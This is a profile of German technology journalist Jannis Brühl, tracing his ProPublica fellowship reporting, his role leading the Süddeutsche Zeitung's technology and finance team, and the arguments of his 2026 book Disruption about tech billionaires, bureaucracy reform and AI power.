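# Jannis Brühl: career as a technology journalist at the Süddeutsche Zeitung

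## How did Jannis Brühl come to cover technology?

Jannis Brühl is a German journalist who leads the technology and finance team at the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a national daily based in Munich. He writes about artificial intelligence and the largest American technology companies, and in January 2026 he published *Disruption*, a book about the politics of technology billionaires. Earlier he worked as an editor and economics writer, and he spent part of the summer of 2013 at ProPublica, a donation-funded investigative newsroom in New York.

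### Studies and economics reporting

Brühl comes from Nuremberg and studied politics and American studies in nearby Erlangen and in Portland, Oregon, according to Medientage München's *Jannis Brühl*, a speaker profile from a media conference. ProPublica's *Jannis Brühl*, an older profile, says he was a graduate student at Portland State University. Neither profile gives dates or a degree. Many German journalists enter the profession through a journalism school or a Volontariat, a paid traineeship at a newspaper or broadcaster. Neither profile mentions such training, and the author note for Brühl's *Disruption* (2026) goes straight from the two universities to the ProPublica fellowship. The note is only four sentences long, though, and he may well have had training that it omits.

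Only the outlines of Brühl's work before 2013 are known. According to ProPublica, he wrote about the euro crisis, the arms trade and Amazon's growing market power in Germany, mostly for Süddeutsche.de, the paper's online edition. Amazon was then as much a subject for competition lawyers as for technology reporters. The German cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, was examining a clause that stopped traders on Amazon's marketplace from offering their goods more cheaply elsewhere. It closed the case in November 2013, after Amazon had dropped the clause for good, according to its *Amazon beseitigt die Verpflichtung zur Preisparität für Händler auf dem Amazon Marketplace* (2013). It is unknown whether Brühl covered the case, but an economics writer interested in Amazon would have had reason to.

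In April 2013 Brühl won a place on the Arthur F. Burns Fellowship, which exchanges journalists between German and North American newsrooms. *U.S.-German Exchange Cultivates the Next Generation of Foreign Correspondents* (Moskowitz, 2013) lists him as an editor at Süddeutsche.de. The fellows were to spend a week in Washington in July and then six weeks with their hosts. The title suggests that the organisers hoped to train foreign correspondents. Most of the Germans listed came from general news desks at broadcasters, magazines and regional papers, and nothing in the programme suggested a focus on technology.

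### At ProPublica

Brühl later wrote a German-language account of his stay, with advice for future fellows, for the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), which runs the exchange. He describes a quiet room near Wall Street where thirty journalists worked on a few subjects, among them the health system, the drone war and failures of the courts. Some of the managers did nothing but look for donors. One or two reporters would work with data specialists under an experienced editor and stay with a subject for weeks, sometimes for years. When a story was ready, ProPublica looked for a partner with a larger audience, such as the New York Times or the public broadcasters PBS and NPR. Brühl warned that anyone coming from a daily or online newsroom would first have to get used to the slow pace, but he considered the time a luxury.

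He had work on his first day because Jeff Gerth and T. Christian Miller (2013) were preparing a long investigation of acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol in the United States and known as paracetamol in Europe. An effective dose is close to one that destroys the liver. ProPublica's *Use Only as Directed* reported that 1,567 Americans died between 2001 and 2010 after accidentally taking too much. In 1977 an expert panel had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, that a warning about severe liver damage was "obligatory". The agency added it 32 years later. For much of that time, Tylenol's manufacturer, McNeil, argued against warnings and dose limits.

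Brühl's job was to find European poisoning figures for Gerth and Miller to compare with the American ones, along with the rules meant to keep the European figures low. He said his work came to two tiny paragraphs, probably the ones on Switzerland and Germany. The Swiss toxicology centre had reported four deaths from 1998 through 2012. Germany reported four in 2010 alone, when the United States had 321. The United States has about four times as many people, so its death rate was about twenty times Germany's. Both European countries allowed only pharmacies to sell the drug, in packs of at most 10 grams, the amount in twenty Extra Strength Tylenol pills.

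Pack size may not explain all of this large gap, because two countries can differ in many other ways, including how they record poisonings. The same article has better evidence from Britain, which restricted pack sizes in 1998. A large study there found that deaths linked to the drug had fallen by 43 percent and estimated that 765 suicides were avoided over eleven years. This evidence is still more relevant to deliberate overdoses than to the accidents at the centre of the investigation.

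Brühl remembered his credit as "Research contributed by", but the line under the article reads "Additional reporting by" and lists six names in alphabetical order, starting with his. The investigation was published no later than 23 September 2013, when IRE (2013), the American association of investigative reporters, linked to it.

Some readers thought the time had been misspent. A critic at Index on Censorship, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, said the investigation had taken two years and $750,000, and claimed to have found the essential advice, not to take too much, on the web in about a minute. That criticism misses most of the story, which was about why the regulator and the manufacturer had taken so long to print such advice on the bottle. After the investigation, the FDA opened a review of its whole system for over-the-counter drugs, as Miller and Gerth reported in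 *FDA Opens Review of Rules for Over-the-Counter Drugs, Including Acetaminophen*, but the timing does not prove that the investigation prompted the review.

Brühl wrote the second piece himself. His report for the ICFJ explains that ProPublica also ran short articles, based on a few days' research, when its reporters could add something to a current debate. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin had brought the United States close to bombing Syria, until a deal with Russia committed the Syrian government to give up its chemical weapons. In *Where did Syria get its Chemical Weapons in the First Place?*, Brühl (2013) looked for the suppliers, which the weapons inspectors had no mandate to do. The historian Juan Cole reposted the article under Brühl's name on 28 September.

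He reported that Syria got help with its chemical weapons first from the Soviet Union and later from West European companies. Syria was described as a "major recipient" of Soviet help in a declassified American intelligence estimate from September 1983, according to which the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had supplied the agents, delivery systems and training. William Webster, then director of the CIA, had told the Senate in 1989 that West European firms were instrumental in supplying chemicals and equipment. Gary Crocker, a former State Department specialist, added that the Germans had come in after the Soviets. The German government had also recently admitted approving the export of more than 100 tons of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006, including hydrogen fluoride, which is used to make both Teflon and sarin.

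The German half of the argument is weaker. The article ProPublica published names no German company that worked on the Syrian programme, and the only one it does name, Imhausen-Chemie, was linked to a poison gas plant in Libya. The German and British governments said they had no evidence that anyone had turned their exports into weapons. Brühl conceded that the full extent of German involvement might never be known, since the other parties in parliament had voted down a Green proposal for a commission of inquiry. Still, the piece was familiar work for an economics reporter. It deals with export licences and companies, and Brühl had already covered the arms trade in Munich.

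Neither article has much to do with technology, but Brühl's account of how his colleagues worked has more. He found it especially exciting to watch ProPublica's news applications team, whose members were both journalists and programmers, a job that he said hardly existed in Germany. They took part in almost every story and built tools that let readers search the data themselves. One tool showed patients which drug companies had paid their doctor, and another gave them information on the quality of dialysis centres. When the New York Times and the Guardian obtained documents about encryption from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the surveillance programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), team member Jeff Larson joined the reporting.

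Much of the raw material came from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records. Most of the staff had several requests pending at any time. Brühl thought the American law opened far more documents than its German counterpart and called such requests a powerful tool. He was equally impressed by the commercial and official databases: PACER for court files, LegiStorm for documents from Congress, and Nexis Public Records, which he called almost eerie because it could show where a person had lived, who the neighbours were and how large the mortgage was. He wished German newsrooms had programs like these.

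### The essay on the NSA

The wish for that kind of database seems slightly at odds with the other piece Brühl wrote in New York, an essay on why Germans dislike having their data collected. Snowden's disclosures, which began in June 2013, had caused anger in Germany, and this gave Brühl an obvious subject. ProPublica had published the essay on its site by 25 August, when a Chicago website, the Beachwood Reporter, reposted it as *Why NSA Snooping Is A Bigger Deal In Germany*, four weeks before Germany voted.

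The usual explanation for German sensitivity is that the Gestapo under the Nazis and the Stasi in East Germany spied on citizens and encouraged neighbours to inform on each other. Brühl accepted this as part of the answer. But the people who dominated German politics and media in 2013, most of them men, had grown up in the democratic West and had no memory of either police force. His alternative explanation was that Germans lack the long American tradition of individual freedoms, having adopted these values from the Western allies after 1945, and so do not take them for granted.

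To support this, he described West Germany's disputes over surveillance. The student movement of the late 1960s opposed emergency laws that would have limited personal freedoms. In the 1970s, while left-wing terrorists were attacking the state, the police began using computers to search databases for people who matched a profile. Many Germans thought these dragnet searches were unfair. In 1987, a national census met with protests and a widespread boycott. Magazines of the period warned on their covers of the "gläserner Mensch", or glass human, whom the authorities could see straight through.

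These episodes are the strongest part of the argument because they show that the worry existed in a democracy, among people the Stasi did not govern. They do not rule out the older explanation, because people can fear a secret police they know only from their parents or school, and census protesters could have had the Gestapo in mind. Angela Merkel, the chancellor at the centre of the affair, is also an awkward exception to the generational point, since she grew up in East Germany.

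Brühl then explained why the spying hurt Germans' feelings. The partnership with the United States had helped Germany return to international politics after the war and the Holocaust, and now the United States was spying on it. Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA collected 500 million pieces of German phone and email metadata a month, more than from any other country in the European Union. Germany's own foreign intelligence service, the BND, later turned out to have handed the data over, though it insisted that the data included no communications of German citizens. Germans remained angry at Washington anyway, which Brühl attributed partly to a low-level anti-Americanism on the left and the right that he called "ugly".

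By 2013 Germany also had seventeen data protection supervisors, one for the federation and one for each state. The state of Hesse had passed the country's first data protection law in 1970. The supervisors had already pressed Google to let residents opt out of Street View, so tens of thousands of German buildings are blurred on it. After Snowden's disclosures, they stopped issuing new licences under Safe Harbor, the arrangement that let companies move personal data to the United States, for instance into an American firm's cloud storage. This passage is the closest to Brühl's later field, because in it an intelligence scandal has become a dispute over whether Europeans can trust American companies with their data.

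He expected the affair to have little effect on the election, even though the opposition had seized on it and a poll had found two-thirds of respondents unhappy with how Merkel was handling it. ProPublica's text gives two reasons. The economy was doing well while much of Europe was in crisis. The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, could also hardly attack Merkel over the affair, because one of their leaders, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, had coordinated the intelligence services under the previous chancellor and deepened their cooperation with the Americans after 2001.

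The forecast proved correct. On 22 September 2013, Merkel's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party won 41.5 percent of the vote, almost eight points more than in 2009. The Greens and the Left, which had taken the boldest positions on Snowden, both lost ground. The result cannot show that his reasons were right, and the timing helped him. Reports that the NSA had targeted Merkel's own mobile phone did not appear until late October, after the election. According to Francis (2014), in *Germany's Hypocrisy on NSA Surveillance*, German outrage had been simmering until then and boiled over with those reports.

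### From economics to technology

Brühl does not say why he took up technology in any of these profiles or in his report on the fellowship. The essay may mark the point when he, as an economics writer, found his subject. Amazon plausibly led him to the market power of technology companies, and the NSA to what those companies know about their users. DLD's *Jannis Brühl*, a profile from a Munich technology conference, describes his current topics as ranging from encryption to artificial intelligence, and encryption was a current topic at ProPublica that summer.

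The dates do not settle it either. Bits & Pretzels' *Jannis Brühl*, a speaker profile from 2026, says that he has reported on Big Tech for the SZ for more than ten years. He therefore started by 2016, possibly after a gap of about two years following his fellowship in New York. There may also have been no gap, since he wrote about Amazon before the fellowship and those articles would count as Big Tech reporting today. He may have kept the same subject while companies like Amazon grew until covering them became a beat of its own.

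His choice of work in New York is weak evidence for a turning point. Gerth and Miller needed someone to find European figures, and Syria was in the news. He wrote that the angry reaction at home to the NSA had made it a good topic for a view from outside. His enthusiasm for reporters who program is stronger evidence, because nobody had assigned him the subject, but he expressed it as advice to future fellows and announced no plans of his own.

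## What does he do at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and what does he report on?

Brühl leads the SZ's technology and finance team and still writes about technology himself. It is unclear when he took over the team. In 2013 he worked mostly for Süddeutsche.de, according to his author page at Truthout, an American news site. The organisers of the DLD conference called him a "tech reporter" when he appeared there in 2022, and the earliest datable descriptions of him as team leader are from 2026. He may have become team leader after the conference, but organisers often use job titles loosely, and "tech reporter" would also fit a team leader who writes.

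The team's name varies too. Medientage München lists Brühl as "Team Leader Money, Work, Tech" and Bits & Pretzels lists him as "Team Lead Money&Tech", though both also say he heads the "digital and finance team". DLD describes him as in charge of the technology and finance reporting "teams", in the plural. These are probably loose translations of the same German title. The only real difference is "work", which could mean that the team also covers jobs and employment, or once did. The Medientage profile is undated but probably older than the Bits & Pretzels one, since it omits his book and gives him ten years on his subject, where Bits & Pretzels has "more than ten".

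Technology and finance may once have been separate at the SZ. An author note in BLM's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medienwelt* (2023), a magazine issue on AI from Bavaria's media regulator, describes the SZ journalist Simon Hurtz as a writer in the paper's "Digital-Team". If that was the team's full name, the SZ added finance later, and Brühl could have led the digital team before the change. But Hurtz may have shortened a longer name.

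None of the profiles describes Brühl's duties beyond leading the team. At most newspapers, someone in his position assigns and edits other people's articles, which leaves less time for reporting.

### His subjects

Brühl covers AI, encryption and Big Tech, and the profiles focus more on the effects of technology than on products. DLD mentions technology's influence on private life, business and politics, and Bits & Pretzels mentions Silicon Valley's impact on German society. The profiles do not name any of his SZ articles, so they don't show what he found or argued.

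It is also unclear how long he has written about AI. Medientage München says he has covered "AI and Big Tech" for ten years. Taken literally, this means he was covering AI well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made it a daily subject for newspapers. But Bits & Pretzels mentions only Big Tech when it says "more than ten years", so AI may have become a large part of his work only later.

None of the profiles mentions a journalism prize.

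### On stage

Brühl also works as a presenter and speaker. At the DLD conference in 2022 he interviewed Neeraj Arora, one of the first employees of the messaging service WhatsApp, a company Brühl covers. Arora presented a new social network, HalloApp, and criticised WhatsApp, which he had come to think was heading in the wrong direction after its sale to Facebook.

On 1 April 2025 he took part in a debate at the SZ's digital summit in Munich, announced in the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *"Power Up!" the Second SZ Digital Summit* (2025). One guest was Björn Ommer, a researcher at the center whose group helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion. The other was Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of the power of technology companies. The debate, "Mehr Elon Musk wagen?" ("Dare to be more Elon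 Musk?"), was about the Silicon Valley mindset. The title plays on "Mehr Demokratie wagen" ("dare more democracy"), Willy Brandt's promise on becoming chancellor in 1969. Musk was cutting federal agencies for the Trump administration at the time, so the question was also about politics.

In January 2026, the month his book came out, Brühl returned to DLD for a panel called "Empowering Humans in Age of AI". The other panellists were Tara Chklovski of Technovation, a non-profit that teaches girls to build technology, Katja Speck of the online investment firm VisualVest, and Saturnin Pugnet of the Auspicious Fund. In its summary, DLD calls the concentration of AI power among a few thousand people a systemic risk, but adds that the other eight billion need not wait for permission to shape the future. Brühl may not share that optimism. He probably moderated both this panel and the Munich debate,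 since he was the only newspaper journalist on either stage, but neither announcement gives his role.

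## What does he argue in "Disruption" and in public about AI?

In *Disruption*, Brühl argues that a few technology billionaires have turned their economic power into political power and now threaten democracy. The German publisher DVA released the book on 21 January 2026 with the subtitle "Die Ideologie der Tech-Oligarchen und das Ende der Demokratie, wie wir sie kennen" ("The Ideology of the Tech Oligarchs and the End of Democracy as We Know ...").

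DVA's description names four of the oligarchs: Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payment company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir; Alex Karp, who runs Palantir; Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, the owner of Facebook; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to DVA, these men like science fiction and feel called to shape the world to their own ideas. It says that since 2024 they have gathered around Trump, who can put those ideas into practice, and formed an oligarchy unlike any the Western world has seen. DVA says Brühl explains why the American tech elite moved to the right and how Europe can make its democracies more resilient, with particular emphasis on digital sovereignty, the ability to run digital systems without depending on foreign companies.

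This is sales copy, and a historian of the American railway and oil magnates might dispute the word "never", but the central idea is Brühl's own. In his article *Protecting the State from Oligarchs*, he also calls the tech oligarchs the vanguard of an attack on the state. The article, based on excerpts from the book, appeared in 2026 on the website of Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin.

### Why the billionaires moved right

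A shared ideology explains some of these men better than others. Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention in 2016. Zuckerberg's company suspended Trump from Facebook in January 2021, after the storming of the Capitol, and Zuckerberg's later change of course could have been ordinary business caution towards a new government.

In *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, Kremers (2026) raises a related objection to a different book, Rainer Mühlhoff's bestseller about a new AI fascism in Silicon Valley. Kremers complains that Mühlhoff lumps together cyberlibertarianism, which holds that the state should leave the internet alone, and neoreaction, a movement that wants to replace democracy with something closer to rule by a chief executive. Kremers argues that this fails to explain why the tech elite is really moving to the right.

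The same complaint applies to Brühl's article. He writes of a "libertarian-authoritarian" attack on the state but does not explain how people who wanted less government came to support a president who wants more power. He hints at a more material cause, though, when he mentions a deepening conflict in the United States between the business lobby and the state. The book has much more room for the question than a short article.

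The critical reception of *Disruption* is poorly documented. The bookseller Schweitzer quotes one favourable review without naming the reviewer or giving a date. The reviewer says that everyone is already talking about digital sovereignty, but that Brühl's "instructive" book is the best argument for finally moving faster on it.

### The case for a better bureaucracy

The article is mostly about German public offices, but it begins with tech entrepreneurs. Brühl writes that they are testing whether something other than Western democracy is possible, and not only in the United States. Some build parallel structures outside the state, and others dismantle government directly. Both approaches exploit how slowly democracies work, which makes the entrepreneurs natural allies of right-wing populists. He gives no examples at this point, but Elon Musk's cuts to American federal agencies would fit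 the second approach.

The attackers' claims are overblown and conspiratorial, but he thinks they resonate with people because the administration often does work badly. His main example is Wohngeld Plus, an expanded housing benefit that Germany introduced in 2023. It brought parts of some municipal administrations to a standstill, and other housing benefit applications took up to 40 weeks as a result. He adds that official language is so opaque that it puts people off filing tax returns, even though many would get money back. He reports that two-thirds of Germans think the state is overburdened.

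Journalists and experts have spent years correcting disinformation, but Brühl thinks corrections aren't enough to counter the appeal of the online communities that spread it. People can also get by without reliable information. He therefore wants the state to persuade people through their everyday dealings with it. If an office is helpful and its letters are easy to understand, the people who use it are less likely to conclude that the state exists for its own sake or serves some people better than others.

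Brühl does not want to dismantle the bureaucracy. He warns that the only alternative to law-abiding, sometimes inefficient officials is the rule of a father figure or patron. The English version of the article accidentally includes the German passage too, which ends the list with "des Führers", a word German readers associate with Hitler. The translator rendered it as "one sole authority".

Several of his remedies come from his opponents. He suggests rereading *Simple Rules for a Complex World*, a standard libertarian work by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, as a plea for a strong but uncomplicated state. He would borrow the habit of designing for the user from the technology companies, and prefers this to "pure legal certainty". He also wants more expertise in the civil service and constant feedback from citizens. He would abolish rules that nobody can justify, if this does no concrete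 harm.

Putting users ahead of legal certainty is riskier than it sounds, because rules also stop officials from treating similar applicants differently. The sociologist Stefan Kühl argues in *Staatsreform*, by Reuschenbach, Gaschke and colleagues (2026), an issue of a journal from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, that equality before the law inevitably comes with bureaucratic rules. Brühl would probably agree, given his warning about patrons, but he does not say whether speed or legal certainty should give way when the two conflict.

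For the reform itself, Brühl relies on an existing body, the National Regulatory Control Council. It examines how much bureaucracy new laws would create and tries to have one old rule removed for each new one. Politicians have repeatedly ignored its recommendations. The council now belongs to the federal ministry for digital transformation, created in 2025, and Brühl hopes this will give it more influence. He also hopes the federal states will soon stop developing separate software for the same task. He thinks business should have a say in cutting bureaucracy, partly to avoid the kind of conflict that broke out in the United States, but that employees and other groups should have one too. He does not want German lobbyists to exploit resistance to American companies.

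His other proposal is to cap political donations. He writes that donations have not yet decided a German election, but that rich people from other EU countries can give unlimited sums and some of them support the radical right. A cap would limit these donations, but it would not prevent the kind of help that Musk gave the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) before the 2025 election, when he endorsed it and interviewed its co-leader, Alice Weidel, on his platform, X.

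### Would it weaken the populists?

Brühl calls administrative reform possibly the most effective weapon against the attack on the state, but his evidence for this is thin. The 40-week wait is a real failure, and the poll suggests that many people have noticed such failures. Neither is evidence that bad service leads people to vote for an authoritarian party, much less that good service would win them back.

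For support, he also quotes the lawyer Julia Borggräfe, who finds the connection between a functioning state and a strong democracy "glaringly obvious". Borggräfe wrote a book on the idea, *Bürokratopia* (2025), whose subtitle translates as "How Administration Can Save Democracy". In a hostile review in Soziopolis, *Die gute Policey des Hauptstadtmilieus*, the reviewer was irritated by how often she tallies the cost of political failures to the taxpayer, such as 243 million euros for an abandoned road toll, and compared her intellectual horizon to that of the taxpayers' lobby. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Brühl, who cares about what citizens experience at the counter and says almost nothing about costs.

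In the passage Brühl quotes, Borggräfe also complains that no party put the subject at the top of its agenda. That may be true of election campaigns, but the idea is popular. In 2024 a reform initiative began under the patronage of the federal president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, and the governing parties included some of its recommendations in their coalition agreement. In April 2025 Michael Kretschmer, the premier of Saxony, argued, much as Brühl does, that a political system that doesn't deliver isn't attractive, and gave cutting bureaucracy as an example of a change people would feel in daily life.

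The political scientist Julia Reuschenbach quotes Kretschmer in her essay in *Staatsreform* and disagrees with him. Her essay is about "deliverism", the belief that voters reward governments that improve their lives. Her first counterexample is Joe Biden, whose administration created jobs and invested heavily in climate policy and education, but whose party then lost to Trump. Her second is the AfD, many of whose voters would be worse off under its economic policies. She argues that people can like what a government does for them and still vote for authoritarians.

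She also draws on *Wie wir wirklich leben* ("How We Really Live"), a 2025 survey study published by the German arm of the tobacco company Philip Morris. It found that people who think the political system performs well also trust it more. Economic growth was the only objective measure linked to trust. Satisfaction with politics was related to results and to how the system works, but most strongly to what political scientists call input, which includes whether people feel represented and heard.

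This finding is awkward for Brühl, who wants the facts to be enough to persuade people. If trust follows people's impressions and has little to do with most measurable results, an office could halve its waiting times without much political effect. The impressions may also depend on trust, since someone who already despises the government will probably rate its offices poorly. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show which comes first.

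The American research that Reuschenbach cites has a similar limit. George Ward and colleagues found that in 2016 Trump did better in counties where people were less satisfied with their lives, whether those counties were rich or poor, mostly white or ethnically mixed. They concluded that the economic and cultural explanations of the vote both describe an unhappy population. A long wait for housing benefit surely makes people unhappy, but so do loneliness and a sense of lost status, which a housing office can do little about. Reuschenbach thinks populists succeed partly because they offer recognition and a sense of belonging that centrist governments, with their technocratic style, do not.

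Reuschenbach's criticism fits Brühl less well than it fits Kretschmer. Biden's record consisted largely of big economic programmes. Reuschenbach distinguishes between the laws a government passes and the changes people notice in their lives, and Brühl is concerned with the latter. His call for citizen feedback also partly answers people's wish to be heard, and a clerk who explains a decision clearly gives them a little recognition. None of the studies she cites in this argument tests whether such treatment changes votes.

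Research on spending cuts gives him some indirect support. *Austerity in Crisis?* (2025), a review of this research, includes an analysis of German voting from 1930 to 1933 that linked harsher austerity to more suffering and more support for the Nazis. The result held up under different methods, which the reviewers take as a sign that the cuts helped cause the extremist vote. The review also covers a study of 24 European countries in which austerity lowered support for governing parties, though voters who abandon a government don't necessarily turn to extremists.

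But cutting people's incomes in a depression harms them much more than making them wait for a form. And even if a failing state drives voters to the extremes, repairing it may not win them back. By then they may belong to what the sociologist Aladin El-Mafaalani, whom Reuschenbach also cites, calls a community of mistrust, a group held together by its members' shared suspicion. Brühl's own pessimism about fact-checking supports this doubt, since someone who dismisses every newspaper can also dismiss a quick housing benefit decision as a lucky exception. His proposal looks more likely to keep people from joining such communities than to get them out, but the case for processing housing benefit in less than 40 weeks does not depend on elections.

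### His view of AI

The article discusses AI only in a few sentences at the end. Brühl calls artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) frightening. But he writes that powerful AI can serve the public interest, as long as OpenAI, Meta or Musk's company xAI do not develop it secretly in "shadowy laboratories". The oligarchs promise liberation from society, rules and the limits of being human. He considers this promise a ruse and wants to preserve humanism against it.

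He does not explain what frightens him. Many researchers fear that people would lose control of a superintelligent system, while others worry more about the power it would give its owners. The article as a whole suggests the second concern, as does his condition about who builds AI and how openly. He does not discuss whether developers could make such a system safe by technical means or should stop trying to build one.

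The condition is also vague. Brühl could want companies to disclose how they train and test their models, or he could want public institutions to develop AI themselves. If he wants companies to release their models, Meta is an odd company to criticize, since for years it let anyone download its Llama models. Grouping the three companies together makes more sense if he objects to their owners and chief executives. Openness alone would not make a superintelligence less frightening, and it might give more people control of one. His remedies for public offices are fairly detailed, but he proposes no specific rule for AI companies.

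He had several chances in 2026 to say more. A few days before the book came out, he was on the DLD conference's panel about AI and concentrated power. The German-American Institute in Heidelberg announced a lecture by him in a series on American democracy under pressure. Its announcement asked how the EU could respond to the billionaires' new power and what forms of digital sovereignty it needed. In Munich, the Amerikahaus, a centre for transatlantic exchange, planned a presentation of the book with the Bavarian office of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats. Rausgegangen's notice for that event, *Buchvorstellung*, largely repeats DVA's description of the book. These announcements show what his hosts wanted to hear about, but what he said may have been quite different.

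Publix listed Brühl as a speaker for its new fellowship for technology journalists in September 2026. According to Publix's *Tech-Journalismus-Fellowship*, a jury picked five journalists for the first group, whose theme was "Ethical AI". The fellows were to learn how AI systems work and how Germany and the EU regulate them.
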